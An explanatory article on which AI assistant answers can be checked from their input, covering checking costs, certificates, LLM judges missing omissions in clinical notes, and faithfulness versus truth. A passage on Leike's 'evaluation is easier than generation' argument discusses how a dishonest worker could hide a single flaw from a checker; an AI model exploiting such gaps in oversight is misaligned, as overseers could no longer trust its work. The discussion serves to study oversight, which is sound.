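# Verifiable and unverifiable tasks for AI assistants, and who does the checking

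## What it means to check an AI assistant's answer

An AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes a request and any material supplied with it and produces an answer, such as a summary, a calculation, some code or a recommendation. Assistants make mistakes, so somebody or something has to decide whether to accept each answer. Sometimes this requires only the material the assistant was given, and sometimes someone has to find a fact about the world that the material doesn't contain. Researchers divide answers into "verifiable" and "unverifiable" roughly along these lines, though they use the words in several conflicting ways.

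An expense claim shows the difference. An employee claims $186 for a dinner. The company's assistant receives a photograph of the receipt, which lists $132 for food, $36 for drinks and $18 for service for four people. It also receives a form on which the employee has written "dinner with client", and the company's policy, which allows $50 a head for client meals. These make up the *input*, which is everything that reaches the assistant for the task, including documents, data and stated rules. The *output* is its answer, "approve $186". Anyone with the input can check that the three amounts add up to $186, and that this is $46.50 a head, which is under the limit. But they can't confirm from the input that a client was at the dinner, because the receipt would be the same if the employee had taken three friends.

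Tax authorities have long faced this problem. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2002) lists what a restaurant receipt must contain to support a business meal (the restaurant's name and location, the date, the amount, and the number of people served) and adds that a document may be evidence of only one element of an expense. The Tax Adviser, an accountancy magazine, drew the same lesson from a 2023 Tax Court case in which a physician lost his deductions because a taxpayer has to substantiate the purpose of an expense as well as its amount. A guide in the Miami Herald recommends noting on the receipt who was present and what business they discussed, because the receipt won't show this. Auditors like such notes, but they are statements by the person claiming the money. An assistant can confirm that the note matches the form, but it still can't verify who attended the meal.

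A *checker* is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an answer, and it can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is accepting a wrong answer, as when a script that adds up the receipt and compares the total with the limit accepts the dinner with friends. A *false rejection* is rejecting a correct answer, as when a script that overlooks the service line gets $168 and rejects the correct total, $186. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training models with partial checks, writes r\*(x,y) = 1 if answer y to problem x is correct and 0 if it is not, and V(x,y) for the checker's verdict. A false acceptance is V = 1 with r\* = 0, and a false rejection is V = 0 with r\* = 1. Only V is available during the training the paper describes.

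A faulty checker can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six kinds of financial document work and scored four of the six against an answer key. One task was to identify a client's category under MiFID II, the EU's rules for investment firms. The client's figures fell below every size threshold, but the key wrongly listed them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. None of the study's automatic safeguards caught the error, and Ahuja found it only because a result looked implausible. This is one incident in a single-author preprint, but the fault was clearly in the answer key.

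The two errors are rarely equally serious. In Ahuja's screening task, where a model compares the parties to an investment with a reference list of names, a missed match is a regulatory incident, while a false alarm only wastes staff time. In the dinner example, a false acceptance loses the company $186, while a false rejection annoys an employee.

### Two questions in one word

Whether an answer is "verifiable" depends on whether the input determines the correct answer and how much effort checking takes.

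There is a simple test for whether the input settles it: could two different situations produce the same input but need different answers? If they could, the answer depends on outside facts, and no checker that sees only the input can be right in both situations. The client dinner and the dinner with friends are such a pair. The sum of the receipt's lines is $186 in either case, and it would be $186 if the employee had forged the receipt. (What the dinner really cost is a different question, and a forged receipt does not settle it.)

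*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications that match in every field and receive the same recommendation from an AI adviser. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under a common definition of "appropriate reliance", the human reviewer should accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Here the reviewer would have to accept one recommendation and reject the other, which could only happen by luck because nothing distinguishes the two cases.

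The word "could" in the test covers every situation the input leaves open, including ones that never happened. For example, Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but a checker who has only the question "Where was Einstein born?" has no basis for choosing Ulm over Munich. A model may well answer correctly because it learned the fact in training. If someone adds an encyclopedia article, the checker can confirm what the article states, but that is enough to verify the answer only if the article is right.

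Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts a related idea into mathematics. Let X be the input and Y the correct output. H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain Y is before anyone looks at the input, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. The "reliability ceiling" of a task is the ratio

R\* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

The ceiling, R\*, equals 1 when the input determines the output. No model of any size can exceed the ceiling, because a model works from X alone, and processing X cannot add information about Y. Suppose that half of all claims like the one above are for real client dinners, and that the paperwork looks the same either way. Then H(Y) is one bit, the input removes none of it, and R\* for "was a client there?" is 0. R\* for "what do the lines add up to?" is 1, because the paperwork determines the total. For the client question,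 real paperwork usually gives a value between 0 and 1, since details such as three children's menus on the bill change the probability that a client was there.

Majumdar then splits the shortfall, 1 − R\*, into a part that more information could close and a part that nothing could close. He calls tasks with no shortfall fully verifiable. Tasks with only the closable part, such as factual questions and medical diagnosis, are "ideally verifiable", and the rest are unverifiable. The scheme fits the same-input test well, with two differences. R\* is an average over a population of tasks, while the test applies to a single case. R\* also leaves out the time and effort of checking, so a formal proof scores 1 whether checking it takes a second or a year.

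The time and effort needed to check an answer vary enormously, even among questions that look alike. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, collects examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A finished Sudoku takes far less work to check than to solve. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out. A novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes a moment to propose and years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as when someone writes an answer key for a competition maths problem and marking it becomes trivial. The effort also depends on who is checking. A colleague who was at the dinner can confirm at once that the client was there.

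Since the two questions are independent, they give four combinations.

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled by the input** | Is this completed Sudoku correct? Compare each row, column and box with the rules. | Does any clause in this 400-page contract conflict with another? The text contains everything needed, but a "no" means comparing every clause with every other. |
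| **Dependent on outside facts** | Is the shop open now? Telephone it. | Does this diet prolong life? Follow many people for many years. |

If the contract has 1,500 clauses, they form more than 1.1 million pairs.

Whether a check settles the question and how much effort it takes are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse if one considers only the Sudoku and the diet among these four cells. The economist Tom Cunningham comes close to treating them as one in *LLM verification* (2025). He takes properties that depend on human judgement to be easy to verify, and properties that depend on facts about the world to be hard to verify. That is plausible as a tendency, but the shop is a counterexample. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, goes further and uses a single number between 0 and 1 for how far a machine can check correctness.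 Standard reports and product strategy both score low on this scale.

A manager can't tell from a single number what to do about a low score, which is what they most need to know. More reading helps with the contract, and a faster or more patient reader helps more. Rereading the receipt doesn't help with the dinner, but one phone call to the client might be enough.

### Judgements with no agreed answer

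Suppose the policy had no dollar limit and only required client meals to be "reasonable". Two finance managers who know who came, what they ate and what it cost may still disagree about whether the $36 of drinks was reasonable, and no phone call could settle it.

*Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) calls a task underdetermined when several incompatible answers satisfy its constraints in the same context, and lists additional data and an evaluation criterion among the remedies. The question about the client needs more data, while "reasonable" needs a criterion chosen by someone with the authority to set it. Once the company writes down $50 a head, checking the answer takes only simple division.

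Majumdar classes such tasks, including creative writing and open-ended advice, as unverifiable. Doshi and Moore (2025), who classify work shared between people and AI in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, suggest that a request for an opinion needs no audit, because nobody has to confirm that an opinion is correct. That seems right for brainstorming, but less so when the opinion decides whether an employee gets her money back.

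Disagreement among people is, on its own, weak evidence that a question has no right answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement of 27% on emotion labels and 46% on hate speech labels in two collections of hand-labelled text. These figures use Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement among labellers to the data, the design of the task and the labellers themselves, and some of what comes from the labellers is plain error.

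*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives two examples of disagreement that clearer instructions or more information can resolve. In a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", some labellers will mark Berlin as a place and others as an organisation, until the instructions tell them which to use. Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Two people could post identical words and deserve different labels, so the same-input test applies here too, and the missing information is a fact from outside the post. Only disagreement that remains after clear instructions and full information belongs among the judgements, and a kappa of 27% does not measure how much would remain.

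Predictions can also look like judgements. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from the psychology of groups between "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer within an agreed system, and "judgmental" tasks, which do not. They class the evaluation of loan applications as judgmental. For deciding who should check what, much of this task seems misclassified, because it involves predicting whether the borrower will repay, and that prediction can be checked later. The bank still has to judge how much risk of default it should accept.

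### Three senses of "verifiable"

In model training, a task is verifiable if a program can score the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method that made the word popular, trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes using task-specific checkers, code execution or external tools to score answers in place of people or a learned model of people's preferences. In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists three requirements: the system can start a fresh attempt, make a great many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. The input doesn't have to contain enough information to determine the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes factual questions among the verifiable domains because a program can look up the answer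 in a database. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that carry their own tests from problems that a program can mark only with a privileged answer key. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks also include the amount of time people spend watching videos, which a program can count although no answer is right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, warns that an automatic score can fail to measure the intended goal.

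In studies of users, the checker is a person. Fok and Weld define verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct, and ask whether an AI's explanation helps somebody do that. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise gave participants AI-generated answers to check against source documents. Verifiability in this sense varies with the person. Fok and Weld draw on psychologists who set four conditions for a solution to be demonstrable within a group: the members share a system of terms and rules, they have enough information, those who could not solve the problem can recognise a solution, and whoever has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to show it. The condition about information is close to asking whether the input determines the answer. The conditions about people have more to do with how much time and effort the check takes.

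Wikipedia's verifiability policy gives the word another meaning. A statement is verifiable if readers can check that it comes from a reliable published source. Editors may not add a statement without such a source, even if they are certain it is true. The policy once summed this up as "verifiability, not truth", which alarmed many outsiders. *Verifiable but not false*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, responds that an article should be factually accurate as well as faithful to its sources.

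The three senses give different results for the same dinner. Suppose auditors have telephoned the clients named in ten thousand old claims and recorded the answers. A program can then score an assistant's guesses about those claims, so "was a client there?" is verifiable in the training sense, although no receipt settles it. In the sense used in the user studies, the question is verifiable for the colleague who was at the table and perhaps not for a clerk in another country. By Wikipedia's standard, a report of the dinner in a reputable newspaper would make it verifiable, even if the reporter had confused the client with somebody else.

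From here on, we use "verifiable" on its own only in names such as RLVR and when describing other people's work. An answer is *settled by the input* if it follows from the input and fixed rules, however long the check takes. It is *dependent on outside facts* if it can differ between two situations with the same input. We always treat the resources a check requires, and who provides them, as a separate question.

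## Answers that the input is enough to check

Even when the input settles an answer, finding that answer and checking it can take very different amounts of work. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest, around 1960, in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. The plain method is to divide by one prime after another. If 8,051 is the product of two smaller numbers, one of them must have a prime factor no greater than the square root of 8,051, which is just under 90, so there are only 24 primes to try. The first that divides 8,051 exactly is 83, the twenty-third on the list, and the other factor is 97.

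The shortcut was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick like this, then started dividing too late to solve the problem. The trick is quick only when two factors are close to the number's square root, and few numbers have such factors.

Anyone given 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051 can check them with one multiplication, however the solver found them. To confirm that both are prime, they also have to try dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Pomerance points out that people can use a factoring method without first proving that it works in general, because they can easily check any factor it produces. For the same reason, they could use a language model that named the wrong factors nine times out of ten.

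Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, while finding the pair is practically impossible. Nobody has proved that factoring must be this hard, though, and better methods have surprised people before. In the 1970s *Scientific American* printed an estimate that one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor, but it was factored by 1994 with a method devised by Pomerance.

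### Certificates

A *certificate* is extra material supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to check. For example, if the question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, the answer is "yes" and the certificate is 83.

NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every correct "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the computer can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions that are not in P, which is written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

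For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is a proof that can be checked quickly, but a "no" answer may not have one. Suppose an assistant has to determine whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A legal path proves that it does, and a checker only needs to follow the path and look out for walls. If the path runs through a wall, the checker should reject it, but the maze may still have another route, so someone who sees only proposed paths can never confirm that the maze has no solution.

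If a maze drawn on paper has no solution, an unbroken line of wall separating the entrance from the exit proves it. Many problems have no known equivalent way to prove that the answer is no. A completed Sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution, but when the grid can be arbitrarily large, nobody knows a short certificate that would always show that a puzzle has none.

Conflicts between clauses in the 400-page contract in the table above are also easier to confirm than to rule out. If the assistant reports that clause 14 conflicts with clause 212, a lawyer can check this by reading those two clauses. Checking a report that no clauses conflict would mean considering more than 1.1 million pairs.

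### Conditions for cheap checking

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks "verifiable" down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
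4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) from the past ten years meet the first four. Most fail the fifth because they mark each answer only right or wrong, but averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

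Karpathy's three requirements (fresh attempts, many attempts and an automatic reward) are looser, because they don't include agreement on what is good. He writes in *Verifiability* that programmers could automate a job like bookkeeping with older software because they could specify every step, whereas a model can learn a job whose steps nobody can specify, if something can score the results.

Neither list requires checking to be cheaper than solving. This becomes clear when one applies them to the hard cases that Wei describes.

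| Task | Work of checking compared with solving | Wei's five conditions | Karpathy's three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two 900-digit numbers | About the same | All met; counting correct digits gives a graded score | All met |
| Fact-check an essay | Often more | Individual claims may have agreed answers, but checking is slow, hard to do in bulk and often noisy | Many attempts are possible, but there is no dependable automatic reward |
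| Competition problem, no answer key | Somebody must solve it or follow the whole solution | Objective truth met; speed and scale not | Many attempts are possible, but there is no automatic reward |
| The same problem, with a key | A single comparison | All met, the fifth by averaging | All met |

The 900-digit sum meets every condition because a computer can redo it instantly, even though checking it takes no less work than computing it. The essay takes longer to check than to write. Wei cites Brandolini's law, a quip that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. Nobody measured the factor of ten, but a model can write a page in seconds, and looking up every claim on it might take an afternoon. Many of the claims also depend on facts outside the essay.

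The answer key makes the competition problem easy to check, but an expert had to solve the problem first to write the key. If that took an hour and the key is used to check 1,000 answers, the expert's work comes to 3.6 seconds per answer. For a single answer the key saves no work, and this is the usual situation in an office, where an employee asks the assistant a question once, about one set of documents. The expert who writes the key does the checking work in advance and can make mistakes in it, as with the faulty MiFID key that Ahuja found.

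Test suites shift the work of checking software in the same way. Reading unfamiliar code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but if someone has written enough test cases, a program can run them all in moments. A test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of. Wei gives an example of a partial key for the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous Dutch players confirms any name that is on it, but if the name isn't there, the checker still has to find out whether the player is Dutch.

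### The claim that checking is easier in general

Some AI researchers rely on a much broader claim. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism about a plan that includes automating alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He calls it a very general principle that holds across many domains. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

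1. For many problems, such as equations, passwords and Sudokus, checking a proposed solution takes less work than finding one.
2. Theory supports this, since P ≠ NP would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check and slow to find.
3. Ordinary work is similar. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, and users can tell that a program is useful even if they couldn't have written it.
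4. People can therefore check work that they couldn't have done themselves, and so they can delegate it to an AI system.

A forum post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, disputes the second step. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP therefore means only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general.

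The post then gives the halting problem as a case where checking an answer is harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since one that prints "hello" will do. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and then does the opposite, running forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

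Several people commenting on the post object that the comparison is unfair, because the writer may choose an easy program while the checker has to handle every program. For example, anyone can see that a program stops if it contains no loops and never calls itself. One commenter compares the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches would require precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

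That seems right as long as whoever does the work isn't trying to fool the checker. An adversary would pick the hardest case to check. An honest programmer can write secure software by keeping to simple constructions, but a reviewer of somebody else's code has to consider every input an attacker might try. A dishonest programmer needs to hide only one flaw. The everyday examples are also less reassuring when the work may be dishonest. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. A defender of the general claim answers that delegation only requires "a meaningful probability of being caught". That is probably enough for expense claims, where a miss costs $186, but not for software in which one flaw lets an attacker in.

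A better reply is to demand a certificate. Another participant points out that it is easy to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes, but very hard to confirm this from the number alone. Whoever made the number had the two primes, so the checker can insist on receiving them. Similarly, a customer can accept only programs that come with a proof that they stop, and send back any whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. This also works against an adversary, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

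A checker that accepts only programs proved correct must reject some correct ones. pron's *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains why. If every true statement about programs had a proof in some logical system, a computer could list the system's theorems until it found one that settled whether a given program stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Some true statements therefore have no proof, including some of the form "this program never stops", which is what one wants to know about a program that controls a pump. The author can often write a different program for the same job that can be proved correct, but this isn't guaranteed.

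The defender also suggests applying the principle a second time. Security holes are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out, so a second AI system could look for holes while people check the ones it reports. He has looked at entries to a contest for deceptive C programs, and says laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. Critics reply that repairing reported holes one by one never shows that none are left, and that holes nobody could recognise would also be missing from any list of examples. Both sides argue mainly from examples, and neither has measured how often such holes occur.

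The counterexamples all have many acceptable answers. Countless programs stop, countless numbers are products of two primes, and countless essays could answer the same question. If a question has only one right answer, as with the 900-digit sum, the checker can solve it again and compare the results, so checking takes at most one comparison more than solving. This doesn't work for the counterexamples, because solving the problem again produces another acceptable answer without showing whether the first was acceptable.

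Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that if there are only finitely many candidate statements about programs, a computer can find sound ones if and only if it can check whether a given one is sound. Trying all the candidates could still take far longer than checking one.

### Presence and absence

Checking whether a text leaves something out is one-sided in the same way as the maze. Suppose an assistant writes a note from the transcript of a medical consultation. A reviewer can show that the penicillin allergy in the note comes from the transcript by quoting one line, but showing that the note omits nothing important requires the whole transcript, the whole note and a standard of importance. If the input includes such a standard, the reviewer can settle the question from the input as a whole, but not from any single passage.

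Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well language models do this. They studied AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations, and "judges", a second set of language models that read the transcript and the note and report problems. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 of the copies a fact is missing, and in 202 a fact is added or altered. They tried eight judges, which differed in whether they checked only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether the team asked them once or eight times.

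The team first measured how often a judge scored the faulty copy below the clean version of the same note, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.5. The eight judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Clinics have no clean version to compare with, so the team also tested single notes. Two judges flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean ones. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and letting an optimiser rewrite the prompt changed how often judges flagged notes but didn't make the judges usable.

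The likely reason is that an omission leaves a model no text to examine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a simpler setting. Models received a poem, a list of numbers or a code change, along with a copy lacking about a tenth of it, and had to identify the missing parts. The best of 14 models averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed items and false reports. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines and scored at least 86%, but their performance fell by 56.9% on average when they looked for omissions. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7%. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Their difficulty is surprising because a few lines of ordinary code can compare two copies of a poem and list every missing line. That kind of comparison doesn't work for a clinical note, which paraphrases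 the conversation, and nobody can mark the gaps without knowing where they are.

Fox and colleagues found that it helped to list the facts the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. They tried this in two ways, both of which missed most of the notes with omissions. A pipeline of several steps flagged a note if it lacked any fact the pipeline had graded critical. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single long prompt, run on a model with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the price ($0.046 a note against $0.45). However, the single prompt gives only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact.

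The separate verdicts matter more than the list. When the team gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a present-or-absent verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. The list can also omit facts, which then go unchecked, but this seems to be a small part of the problem. On consultations that the team wrote themselves, the extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had recorded.

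Deciding which facts are important is a larger problem. Two models that graded the same facts without written guidance agreed at a kappa of only 0.177. With a *rubric*, a written list of grading criteria, agreement rose to 0.662, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a different set of facts. The choice of threshold also matters a lot. When the pipeline also flagged missing facts graded one level below critical, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the clean ones, because good notes routinely leave out minor details.

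Omissions are surprisingly hard to create, even deliberately, because clinical notes repeat facts. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks. In 57 of the test notes, the main statement of a fact was gone but a restatement remained elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining statement is usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader may not look, though such a note is arguably not deficient.

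The exact rates are open to doubt because the errors were planted, the physician who validated the material is one of the authors, and the authors run one of the tested judges in their own business. On 261 notes from real products, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt, so a clinic would have to set its own thresholds. The gap between additions and omissions seems more reliable, because it also appeared with judges from a second model family. That gap may be specific to machines. In an earlier study cited by the team, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But that was a different task, and the physicians didn't have the source documents.

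However, the pipeline's overall score, which reflects how many of the listed facts appear in the note, was worse than all eight plain judges at detecting added or altered content (0.66), since inventing a symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. Anyone who uses such a pipeline therefore needs a second check of whether the transcript supports each statement in the note.

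## Faithful to the source and true of the world

Checking that a transcript supports each statement in a clinical note tests the note's *faithfulness*, meaning an output's agreement with its source. *Factual truth* is an output's agreement with the world. The two usually coincide, because most sources are right about most things, but a note can report exactly what a patient said and still be wrong about the patient.

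*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines the possible relations between a summary and its source. D is the source document, E is outside knowledge of the world, and s is a sentence in the summary. D ⊨ s means that D implies s, ¬s is the denial of s, and D ∪ E is the document combined with the outside knowledge. Knowledge of the language, such as what ordinary words mean, comes with the document and is not part of E. The examples below come from the paper and are slightly shortened.

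| Relation | In symbols | The source | The summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from D | D ⊨ s | Eugene received the 2021 athletics championships without bidding, as Osaka did for 2007. | Eugene was not the first host to avoid a bidding process. |
| Follows only from D and E together | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. | Nicklaus won the Masters golf tournament six times. |
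| Contradicts D | D ⊨ ¬s | José Aldo makes the eighth defence of his title, against Conor McGregor. | This is McGregor's eighth defence of the title. |
| Supported by neither | None of the above | The day's five holes-in-one equalled a record. Camilo Villegas scored two of them. | Villegas tied the record by scoring two. |

A reader can classify the sentences about Eugene and McGregor from the article alone. To classify the Nicklaus sentence, the reader also has to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. A golf fan may not notice that this is outside knowledge, and so may label the sentence faithful when another careful reader doesn't.

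"Supported by neither" covers both sentences that outside knowledge refutes and sentences for which nobody found any evidence. In practice, E was whatever the two graduate students labelling the sentences could find with a web search. Someone deciding whether to publish a summary would want to know whether a sentence had been refuted or just lacked evidence.

The scheme has no category for a sentence that is faithful but false, because Ding and colleagues assume that D and E never conflict. They need an assumption like this because, in standard logic, contradictory premises imply every sentence, so a document that conflicted with the facts would, combined with them, "support" any sentence. But sources sometimes do conflict with the facts. If an employee's expense form falsely lists a client dinner, an assistant that reports the dinner as the form describes it is faithful to the source but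 wrong.

Research on automatic summarisation has an older pair of terms that cover part of this distinction. An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents what the source contains. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true. The McGregor sentence is intrinsic, and the Nicklaus sentence is extrinsic even though Nicklaus did win six times. The terms don't match the table exactly, since the Villegas sentence garbles facts from the article and would probably count as intrinsic. Some later writers use "intrinsic" for checking a claim against the cited source and "extrinsic" for checking it against the world.

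Models often add true information that the source doesn't contain. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, written by models that included GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 74% followed from the document, 15% contradicted it or had no support anywhere, and 9% needed outside knowledge. For GPT-5, only 6% were unfaithful, while 16% fell into a "not sure" group. Across all the models, that group consists mainly of sentences needing outside knowledge. These models are no longer new, but the figures suggest that as models make fewer plain errors, more of the difficulty comes from their correct additions.

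Language models are poor at recognising such additions. When Ding and colleagues asked several models to label the sentences, the models found few of those that needed outside knowledge and mostly labelled them faithful. This is probably because the models had learned about green jackets in training and missed that the article never explains them. A model asked to compare a summary with its source may therefore be checking part of the summary against its own memory, which nobody has inspected and which may be wrong.

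### Correct citations for false claims

A deep research agent is an assistant that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. A common way to score the report is to open each cited page and have a model judge whether it supports the claim. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how false claims affect this kind of score.

They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each made up of a correct claim and a plausible false version, and gave every claim a citation that supported it. They then replaced a growing fraction of the correct claims with the false ones, from none to all. The citation-matching score from DeepResearch Bench, an existing benchmark, stayed flat throughout. Their own factuality score ignores the citations. It extracts each claim, turns it into a neutrally worded search query and compares the claim with the results. This score fell steadily, closely tracking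 the true error rate.

The flat line follows from the score's definition, because the score measures only whether a claim matches its citation, and every false claim came with a matching citation. The fall in the search-based score is the main finding, but the evidence for it is weak. With 15 pairs, replacing one claim changes the error rate by almost seven percentage points, and the team tested its own metric on false claims it had prepared itself.

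A correct source can also become wrong as the facts change. For each of 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, Ben Avraham and colleagues generated one report with information current in December 2025 and two that simulated knowledge ending in January 2025 and January 2024. On the existing benchmark, the current reports and the January 2025 reports scored almost the same for comprehensiveness (50.02 and 50.04). Its criteria included whether the report identified the law behind the ban, which an old report can do. On a checklist that an agent built from fresh searches, the current reports scored 79.35, the January 2025 reports 44.80 and the January 2024 reports 22.34. One item was whether the report gave 23 January 2026 as the deadline for the sale. Such a checklist also goes out of date, so someone has to rebuild it whenever the facts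 change.

Reports can also be accurate and badly cited. Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source research agents. The one built on LangChain had the best score for citations, 15.92 out of 100, and the worst for factuality, 44.64. The one built on Smolagents scored 58.15 for factuality but only 4.78 for citations, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a source. Three agents are far too few to show that better citations generally go with less accurate claims.

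A report can cite its sources correctly, get its individual facts right, and still reach a conclusion that nobody has properly tested. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a history report in which every reference is genuine and supports the sentence attached to it. But its main claim, about what caused an event, repeats an earlier historian's without going back to the primary documents that count against it. Checking each reference wouldn't reveal this, because the report never discusses those documents.

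### Comparing a note with a transcript

Comparing an output with its source can take a lot of judgement, even when the source is fixed and complete, as an audit of AI scribes shows. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also ran the study of omissions described above, put 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and the team wrote 40 itself.

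The team looked for errors in two stages. First, a language model read every note 12 times. Each of 11 passes looked for one particular kind of failure, and the other looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors, then discarded those it judged unimportant, which left 5,898. Second, two models from different developers read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each remaining candidate. A third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, many of them duplicates, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) had at least one.

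Many of the findings need no medical training to understand. Two products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. One note gave the patient's name, which was inaudible on the recording, as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. In another consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately corrected himself, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

However, the 31.3% depends heavily on the instructions the team gave the reviewing models. The standard instruction was to refute a proposed error if there was any defensible way to do so, or when in doubt. For 115 of the notes, the team had one of the two models review the same 1,295 proposed errors again, with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The model now had to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note went into the record, even if it was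 minor or arguable.

| | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed errors upheld | 121 (9.3%) | 1,023 (79.0%) |
| Notes with at least one upheld error | 27.8% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, the model also upheld every error it upheld under the strict one. The results also depended on the model. Under the strict instruction, the other model upheld 17.8% of the same proposed errors and flagged 54.8% of the notes. Fox and colleagues say neither end of the range is the true rate.

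Much of the difference is about which errors matter. The strict instruction let a model reject a proposed error as trivial or as normal practice in clinical notes, even if the note did depart from the transcript. The clearest example is text under the wrong heading, where the only dispute is whether the misplacement is worth correcting. The strict panel of models upheld 4.3% of these cases in the sample, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

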